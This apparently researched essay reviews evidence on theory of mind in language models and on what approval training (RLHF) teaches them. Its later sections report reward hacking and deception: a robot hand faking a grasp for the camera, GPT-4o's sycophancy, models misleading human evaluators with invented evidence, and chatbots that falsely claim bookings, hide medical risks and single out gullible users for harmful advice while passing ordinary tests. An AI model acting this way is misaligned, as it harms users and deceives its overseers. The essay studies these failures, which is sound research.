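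Larger tests contain a similar hint. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's scores on a paraphrased version of ToMi, a benchmark of stories about moved objects. At its highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions, where the character's belief is correct. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did the opposite, scoring 38.5% and 80.5%. A model that treated every story as a false-belief story would score 100% and 0%, which is not far from o3-mini's result. With less reasoning effort, o3-mini was more balanced, at 62.5% and 65.5%. For the older o1, by contrast, more effort improved the true-belief score.

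Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, also found that every model they tested performed much worse on altered false-belief tasks. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved performance overall but worsened it on some kinds of alteration.

Harder benchmarks add characters and events, which makes failures difficult to interpret. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that uses a formal planning language to parse a story and track its events, which raised models' scores substantially. If a model does well once it has an accurate record of who was where, its earlier mistakes probably came from losing track of the story rather than from misunderstanding the characters' beliefs. By the same reasoning, a high score on such a benchmark may mostly reflect good record-keeping.

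### Using what a character believes

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it when predicting behaviour. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which Mary picks up a can of mouldy chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answer that she doesn't know about the mould. But when asked what she will do next, they often predict that she will report the mouldy chips instead of paying for them.

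The example matches the design of SimpleToM, a benchmark of 1,147 stories by Gu and colleagues. Each story comes with a question about what the character knows, one about what the character will do, and one that asks for a judgement. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) gives their results for leading models as over 95% on knowledge, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on judgement. Every question has two possible answers, so the last two scores are worse than guessing. The errors were evidently systematic, and the models seem to have answered as if Mary knew everything stated in the story.

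SimpleToM dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a related weakness in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), where it had to plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. Its odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. People also found false beliefs harder to create, so the gap alone isn't evidence of a shortcut.

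The gap in SimpleToM resembles BERT's failure to use its knowledge of grammar, so a good score on questions about beliefs doesn't establish that beliefs guide what a model does.

### Training a small model on beliefs

Because researchers choose the data in a training experiment, it can reveal where a shortcut came from, which tests on finished models rarely do. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and it earned a reward of 1 if the answer was right, plus 0.1 for following the required format.

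One of Sarangi and Salam's training sets was Hi-ToM, which consists of template stories about people who move objects and leave rooms. Its questions have up to four layers of belief. "Where does Sally think the milk is?" is first-order, and "Where does Alex think Sally thinks Anne thinks the milk is?" is third-order. Each question has 15 possible answers. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on different orders, with 900 questions each, and tested them on all four orders.

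| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model did best on the simplest questions, as a person would. Training on the first three orders raised its average from 44.4% to 82.9% but reversed the pattern, so that it did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen in training. A copy trained only on fourth-order questions lost almost half of its accuracy on first-order ones, although someone who could really follow four layers of belief would be able to follow one.

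The improvement didn't carry over to other tests. On OpenToM, a benchmark with longer and more varied stories that Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, the model trained on the first three orders scored 59.9%, compared with 59.2% before. Another copy was trained on yes-or-no questions from the FANToM benchmark about who knows what in a conversation. Its score on those questions rose from 27% to 91.5%, but its score on questions that asked for a list of the people who knew a fact fell from 43% to 40.9%. It had apparently learned to answer one type of question without learning to work out who knew what.

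Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models trained in this way exploit statistical patterns in the data instead of acquiring a general theory of mind. They suspect that Hi-ToM's templates contain some pattern that becomes more useful at higher orders, but they don't identify it.

### The rule behind Hi-ToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026) trained a model on Hi-ToM, saw the same reversal and found a rule that could explain it. Under this rule, the answer to the question about Alex, Sally and Anne is wherever the milk was when Alex left the room, regardless of Sally and Anne. The rule gets 95% of Hi-ToM right, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order questions. For a first-order question, it is close to proper reasoning, since people generally go on believing what they last saw. For higher-order questions it is a shortcut, because it skips all the beliefs inside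 Alex's belief.

The rule doesn't match Sarangi and Salam's results exactly. If it answers 95% of all questions and 99% of the harder ones correctly, it must be right on roughly nine in ten of the easier ones. But their models scored 73.3% or less on first-order questions after training on third- or fourth-order ones. Those models probably learned something related but cruder.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight benchmarks. They showed a language model sample questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules. They turned each rule into a short program, tried it on other questions, and flagged the benchmark if a rule beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, were associated with the right answer. Four benchmarks failed the audit: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM.

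In ExploreToM, for example, many questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For questions about containers, naming the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, these two rules give the right answer for 87% of the benchmark. In FANToM, an answer option that says the text "does not provide" some information is always wrong.

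Not all of these rules are shortcuts in the full sense. In ToMi, the rule for "Where is the apple really?" is to name the last place someone put it, which is the correct answer. But the question isn't about anyone's belief, so a model can earn the reward without considering beliefs.

Answer options may also mislead models that haven't trained on these benchmarks. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Hi-ToM without the list of options. They think the models had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out the answer. They also report that longer responses were more often wrong, but this finding is less secure because their 2,048-token limit may have cut off some answers. R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of that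 limit.

### How the data affects what a model learns

Zhong and colleagues took the model that Sarangi and Salam had used and trained it on ExploreToM, which has many shortcuts, and on OpenToM, which had passed the audit. They compared supervised training, which gives the model only the correct answers to imitate, with reinforcement learning in which the model reasons before it answers. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark used for training and on others.

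| | ExploreToM (trained on it) | Hi-ToM | OpenToM (trained on it) | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | ExploreToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | OpenToM | OpenToM |
| Before training | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Training on ExploreToM brought the model close to a perfect score on that benchmark but made it worse on Hi-ToM, whichever training method was used. The logical consistency of its written reasoning, as graded by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model improved on both of the other benchmarks. Reasoning mattered as well as reward, because reinforcement learning without reasoning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, less than supervised training.

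They also ran a counterfactual test on OpenToM. They made a small change to each story that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning with reasoning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised training. From such figures one can calculate the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that the model also got right after the change:

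(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

This is (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891, or about 79%, for reinforcement learning with reasoning, and about 59% for supervised training. A model that ignored the change would give the same answer both times and score 0%, so the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning must have depended on at least some of the words that determine a character's attitude.

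These results suggest a different explanation for what Sarangi and Salam found. All three of their training sets, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, are on the list of benchmarks with shortcuts, while OpenToM, where their models failed to improve, is not. The models may have learned shortcuts because shortcuts worked on the training data, not because reinforcement learning can't teach a small model anything more general. Zhong and colleagues make this argument about another study, by Lu and colleagues (2025), which used Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Extending it to Sarangi and Salam is an inference.

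The comparison isn't controlled, because Zhong and colleagues used more training questions, a different algorithm and a much higher learning rate. Their evidence of transfer is also modest. The gain on ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations, was only 2.9 percentage points, and the other tests of transfer used ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, which both have shortcuts. A model could do badly on Hi-ToM because it had learned ExploreToM's shortcuts instead of Hi-ToM's. The audit may also have missed some shortcuts in OpenToM.

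Still, the main point is consistent with the retraining experiments on texture and word overlap, where changing the data changed which rule a network used. Researchers can discard a benchmark that fails an audit, but they have less control over approval data, which depends on what users want and how they ask for it.

### Beliefs inside the network

Since a shortcut and a belief can produce the same answers, some researchers look at a model's internal activity instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers gave the models false-belief stories and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of internal activity. The probes could decode what the protagonist believed separately from what was true in the story. When the researchers pushed the activity along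 the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, including on tasks the probes hadn't been trained on. The same review reports evidence that belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Decoding shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a probe found the force of gravity in a network trained on planetary motion, though that network may never have used it. The belief probe may also have found something that merely accompanies a false belief, such as the protagonist leaving before the object moves.

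Intervention proves more than probing does, because if changing the activity changes the answer, the activity plays some part in producing it. But this doesn't prove that the activity represents a belief. A model that follows the Hi-ToM rule has to work out where the milk was when Alex left. A probe could decode that location, and changing the activity that encodes it would change the answer, so a shortcut could pass both tests.

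Combining these methods with altered stories would be more informative. Suppose John returns to a room where the cat is now visible in a transparent box. If the probe for John's belief still indicates the spot where he left the cat, the network is probably representing where he last put it. If the probe indicates the box instead, the network is representing something closer to what John now believes.

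*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) traces the computation in a larger model, Llama-3-70B, by swapping parts of its internal activity between pairs of simple stories and observing how the answers change. The model seems to tag characters, objects and their states by order of appearance, then use the tags to look up the state that belongs to the right character. When the story states that one character can see another, a further tag lets the model look up what the observed character did. This is more systematic than a rule about labels, since the same procedure works for any names and objects. But tracking beliefs in these stories is much simpler than predicting how a new person will react, because the stories state who can see whom and none of the characters wants anything.

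*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) used probes on LLaMA2-Chat-13B to decode its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Changing those estimates inside the network changed its replies, so the model was using them. But traits like these are much simpler than beliefs. Two users of the same age, education and income could still want opposite things from a review of a business plan. An estimate of a trait could be part of a rich model of the user, or it could be just another cue for choosing a reply, such as a sign that the user is easy to sway. LLaMA2-Chat had trained on both ordinary text and human ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate what it learned about users from each.

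## What do systems trained on human approval learn about people?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method in which a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and chooses the better one, and the system learns from those choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained this way to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on the video to be holding it.

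The trick works because a single camera's image contains little information about depth. Early in training, a robot moves more or less at random, so its hand would sometimes have ended up between the camera and the object. If people preferred those clips to ones where the hand was visibly in the wrong place, training would have made that position more common. This kind of trial and error can find a limit of human perception without the policy having to represent either that limit or the person watching.

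The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would also have exposed the trick. A system that represented what viewers can see might have adapted to the new view, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that this one could.

People's choices also gave the system little information from which to learn psychology. In the same project, another simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, each providing at most one bit of information. A person made these choices in less than an hour.

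### How ratings become a reward

Developers train chatbots in a similar way, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A one-point lead makes it 73%, and a three-point lead makes it 95%. The policy then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the original language model, because otherwise the policy can drift into strange text that scores well.

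People usually don't rate the replies in this last stage, so a policy can earn reward by exploiting either something people really like or a mistake in the reward model's predictions of what they like. Only the first has much to do with human psychology.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the effect of length in three datasets. On WebGPT, which contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, RLHF raised the average length of a model's answers from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for dialogues with computer-generated preferences and 53% for technical questions with preferences based on upvotes.

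The people who rated WebGPT's answers only slightly preferred longer ones, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model had low confidence on most training examples, and that its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer. Research on availability would lead us to expect this, since length is much easier to extract from a text than why one answer is better.

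Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for getting close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length reward did one percentage point better than ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but length alone didn't determine their choices. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length training. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description.

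### Quirks of the reward model and tastes of the raters

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterfactual test of reward models on five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness). A language model rewrote replies to add one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of all pairs. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so people mildly disliked them overall.

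The averages combine features that people like with features that only the reward models scored highly:

- Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. A policy that earns reward by being vague has mostly learned about its reward model.
- Lists were a real taste. Reward models chose the version with a list about as often as people did. In the data used to train them, people chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one.
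- Reward models also chose flattering replies at about the same rate as people, but the two disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so a reward model that picked without regard to their choices would have disagreed on about 50%. It had roughly the right rate but was poor at predicting which flattering replies people would like. Some of the disagreement must also be noise, with only three judgements per pair.

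Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models chose flattering replies about 75% to 85% of the time. A policy trained on such judgements could become far more flattering than people want.

The researchers then gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the reply with the added feature always lost. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, most of all for vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models hadn't favoured more than people did. As in the earlier retraining experiments, changing the data changed which cues the network used, but here it could also suppress a cue that tracked a real preference.

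### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The version Meta had released to the public was different, and it later ranked below several older models.

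LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). The site changed its policy and published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers. Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

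Arena, as the site is now called, later estimated how models would rank if their answers had the same style, tone and number of emojis. Experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. This suggests that Maverick won some of its votes because of its style, tone or emojis. But Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, warn that the analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

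A model can win votes like this without representing voters. Arena had published a similar analysis of length and formatting in 2024, so developers already knew that style affected its rankings and could have trained for it. Meta also tested 27 private models on the site before the release. Choosing the most popular one would favour whatever style voters like even if none of the models contained any information about voters, because the selection process would supply that information.

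### The GPT-4o update

The closest real case to the thumbs-up chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

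OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, changed how the model used its memory of users, and gave it more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report a test of the thumbs data alone, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from that data.

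Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. These users came from the same population as those whose feedback had supplied the reward, so a shortcut could easily pass the user trial.

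OpenAI reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A single rule, to strengthen whatever attitude the message expresses, could produce all of this, including the different replies to anxious and angry users that may look like adaptation to each person's psychology. The policy would have to recognise the attitude, which a language model can do after pretraining, but it wouldn't have to work out why the user holds it or what the user hopes to get from the reply.

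Under this rule, the chatbot would tell Anna that her business plan is sound and tell Ben that his has a flaw, regardless of which plan was better. If Ben pasted in his plan without mentioning his suspicion, he would probably get praise he didn't want. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the model followed such a rule, but the behavior it describes doesn't require a more complex one.

### Misleading human evaluators

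RLHF can produce chatbots that people like too much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also produces chatbots that make people believe false things, which is a separate problem. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and did two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

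For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from LMArena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how often they judged incorrectly, and how often they approved an output that was wrong.

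| | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from LMArena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became barely more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so the evaluators hadn't become careless.

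The models invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training on human approval, but after training the evidence was more believable and they contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs could then pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those written before training usually failed the first. The programs were also harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

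Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that it learned to pass easy tests, which people also happen to use when they check programs. Its reward came from an automatic check, so training gave it no direct information about any evaluator's reactions. It still misled people because their tests missed many of the same errors as the automatic check.

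Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During RLHF, the question-answering model received only the first part of each passage, up to 482 tokens, though the passages averaged about 5,000. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the question-answering model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

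They then repeated the LMArena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Because accuracy didn't fall as reward rose, they no longer counted this as reward hacking. But that standard also excludes a model that learns to sound more convincing without becoming more accurate, which is close to what Wen and colleagues set out to measure in people.

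*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many developers also have to shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and that developers would normally treat them as bugs.

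The critics have the stronger argument about how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF. A model that can't see the relevant part of a story can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn reward only by sounding right. But the critics didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so the rise in false approvals still holds for these particular models. It suggests that models trained on approval can learn what makes an argument convincing when they can't learn the correct answer. The criticism affects the programming result less. About a third of the problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

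### Is "people like agreement" a model of people?

All of these systems could have done what they did without a model of any individual, by exploiting tendencies that most people share. Most people like lists, misjudge depth in flat video, and trust a plausible quotation when they have only three minutes to check it.

Ordinary RLHF makes it hard to learn about individuals. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply, with no input identifying the rater. If Anna and Ben send the same message but want opposite things, it can at best predict the average of their reactions. The policy then learns to produce replies that an average rater would approve of, except where the wording of a prompt reveals something about the person who wrote it.

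Still, "people like agreement" is a crude but true generalisation about human psychology. Agreement wins approval from strangers and on subjects that never came up in training, whereas the robot hand's trick depended on the position of one camera. A policy also has to identify what someone thinks before it can agree with them. This rule counts as a model of people if such a model is anything that predicts how new people will react.

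The rule that people approve of flattery is not a general model of minds, because it covers one reaction and doesn't specify when that reaction will fail. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the flattering reply only about half the time, possibly because the flattery was aimed at whoever had asked the question, whereas ChatGPT's users were rating flattery of themselves. Someone who understood why people enjoy flattery would expect that difference, but the rule alone doesn't predict it.

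A counterfactual test could distinguish a policy that just agrees with users from one that infers what they want. Ben might send the same plan twice, with the same confidence and without saying what he wants, first mentioning that his last business failed because nobody warned him, and then that it failed because he lost his nerve. A policy that just agrees would praise the plan both times, while one that infers his wishes would be more critical the first time. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't report any test like this.

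A model that failed might still have represented more about people than it used, just as BERT represented more about grammar than it used. GPT-4o's sycophancy is much stronger evidence of what the reward encouraged than of what the model could represent.

OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. A chatbot with a record of past conversations can tell two users apart even when they send the same message, so training on their approval could reward it for treating them differently, such as by flattering only the one who is easy to sway.

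## Do trained systems learn which people are exploitable, and by what signs?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether approval training teaches a chatbot to single out users who are easy to sway, and which signs it can use to find them.

### Training on simulated ratings

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful advice. Its users were simulated by language models prompted to respond as a person would, and a rating model scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot was trained on both groups and then held new conversations, and this cycle repeated until the ratings stopped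 rising.

There were four settings. In the first experiments, every user in them would reward bad behaviour:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling or drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of wanting one.
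- In advice conversations, users were undecided about something risky, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Like GPT-4o's sycophancy, they work even if the model doesn't tell users apart. To study whether it would learn to do so, Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting.

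### Two users in a hundred

Some users in the mixture were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. One line in the rating model's instructions made them gameable. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to.

The chatbot didn't see that line, but it did see the user's message and a stored history with the user's age, job, problem and character traits. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the histories. It was told to give susceptible users traits that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others traits that implied independence.

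Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while behaving normally with the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The two versions sent the same message and differed only in their traits. When Mateo was described in his history as receptive to feedback, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When he was described as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

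The average ratings show how training on different mixtures changed the chatbot.

| Susceptible users in training | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Training a chatbot only on susceptible users did not reward it for distinguishing them from other users, who hated its replies. A chatbot trained on a mixture of the two groups did well with both. It received less reward from susceptible users than the first chatbot did, so its targeting was probably less consistent or its advice less extreme.

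Targeting earned an extra 2.2 points from 2% of users, which added only 0.044 points to the overall average, while the improvement with everyone else added about 0.34. The model may have learned the strategy anyway because training used only the best and worst conversations, so a few high ratings could have had a large influence.

Ordinary tests didn't reveal the targeting. On two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 before training. These tests don't include histories of gullible users, and the chatbot behaved well without that cue. Removing the cue therefore hid the problem, although removing a cue usually exposes a shortcut.

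### Red and blue

"Gullible" comes close to naming what the chatbot had to find. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other signs, this time with half of the users susceptible:

- **Favourite colour.** Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. One user had a lucky red armband, for example, and another kept a blue stress ball at work. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with gullible and independent traits.
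- **Clear differences in the first message.** There was no stored history, but susceptible users tended to ask for permission, for example by asking whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible. The chatbot again learned faster than it had from the gullibility traits.
- **Subtle differences in the first message.** The chatbot had trouble telling users apart after one message but did better when it could also read their second.
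- **No difference at the start.** Only the user's second message could reveal which kind of user it was. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour easily but often misjudged users.

In the last two experiments, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour experiment is the most direct evidence that approval training can teach a surface cue of exploitability. People who like red aren't known to want a therapist to approve of their gambling, so neither pretraining nor a good model of minds could have supplied the connection. The chatbot could learn it only from the ratings, and it couldn't represent why the cue worked because the connection was arbitrary.

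However, colour was the only sign available, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn an arbitrary cue quickly, but not that it would prefer one to evidence of what users want. Someone who understood people very well would also notice, after enough ratings, that users who like red reward bad advice. A better test would provide both colour and evidence of what users want in training, then present users for whom the two conflict, such as one who likes red but begs the chatbot to talk him out of gambling. Williams and colleagues didn't try this with colours, but they did something close to it with gullibility.

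### What "gullible" might mean to the chatbot

The result with gullible users has two possible explanations. The chatbot may have used what it learned in pretraining about gullible people, or it may have treated the traits as an arbitrary label, like a red armband. Either would produce the same behaviour with the users in training.

The chatbot couldn't have worked out from gullibility alone that harmful advice would get high ratings. A patient who believes everything a therapist says could be talked out of gambling as easily as into it, but the simulated users gave high ratings only to replies that approved of what they were tempted to do. The chatbot had to learn this from the ratings, or from the users' messages, which Claude had instructions to write with hints about what each user wanted to hear.

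Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning, because it could make a safety-trained model more careful. Availability could also explain the difference in speed. The word "red" appeared in much the same form in every history, whereas gullibility was phrased in many ways, so the chatbot had to recognise that "follows suggestions without questioning" and "believes the chatbot's advice is infallible" describe the same sort of person. That takes knowledge of language from pretraining, but not necessarily a model of how such a person will react.

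In further tests, a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users advised against methamphetamine when a user asked whether to try it. When the researchers added two gullibility traits to the user and changed nothing else, the chatbot recommended the drug.

They then invented Micah, who had the same traits but had always opposed taking methamphetamine and, according to his history, had been told by thousands of doctors that it would certainly kill him. Unlike the susceptible users in training, who were tempted by something harmful and wanted approval for it, Micah wasn't tempted. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. This is close to a counterfactual test, since the user's wishes changed while his traits stayed the same, and the chatbot responded to the traits.

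I think this is the best evidence that the chatbot had learned a shortcut, though it is only one extreme, handmade case. The chatbot might also have represented Micah's wishes and expected him to give them up since, according to his history, he viewed the therapist's words as absolute truth.

The chatbot's written reasoning sometimes looks more like psychology. When a user, Timi, wanted an expensive handbag, the chatbot wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it would use this to its advantage. But the researchers' prompt had pressed it to keep explaining its motives, and most of its explanations claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. In another case, the chatbot urged a user, Pedro, to take methamphetamine and praised him as an amazing taxi driver,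 although according to his history he owned a restaurant.

### How reliable does a sign have to be?

The 2024 version of *On Targeted Manipulation* says that the exact difference between users' histories "does not matter". The published version says only that the chatbot may learn similar behaviour from other signs. The average ratings suggest that this caution is justified.

A harmful reply gains about 4.3 points with a susceptible user (8.6 instead of 4.3) and loses about 5.4 with anyone else (1.4 instead of 6.8). If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, a harmful reply pays when

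p × 4.3 > (1 − p) × 5.4

This is true when p is above about 56%. Now suppose that 75% of susceptible users show some sign and 20% of the others show it too, the same rates as for harmful conversations in the two hardest experiments. If half of all users are susceptible, 79% of those who show the sign are susceptible, so the chatbot does better by targeting them. If only 2% of all users are susceptible, just 7% of those who show the sign are, and the chatbot would do better to ignore it.

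When 2% of users are susceptible, targeting them by a sign is worthwhile only if the sign is about 60 times as common among them as among everyone else. The gullibility traits could meet this standard because the researchers intended them only for susceptible users. In the experiments with subtle signs, half of the users were susceptible, so the two results together don't show that a chatbot can find a tiny minority from subtle signs.

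A chatbot could still reach that standard by combining signs. Four independent signs as strong as the one in this example would be enough, since each multiplies the odds by 3.75. Training may therefore favor a chatbot that uses more than one cue, though not necessarily one that models minds.

Real conversations contain possible signs that a user is exploitable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that some users tell an assistant that they are completely isolated, that they are harming themselves, or that the assistant is their "only outlet". But distressed users won't necessarily reward harmful advice. Some may give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encourages them to do something dangerous.

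### Models that companies instruct to sell

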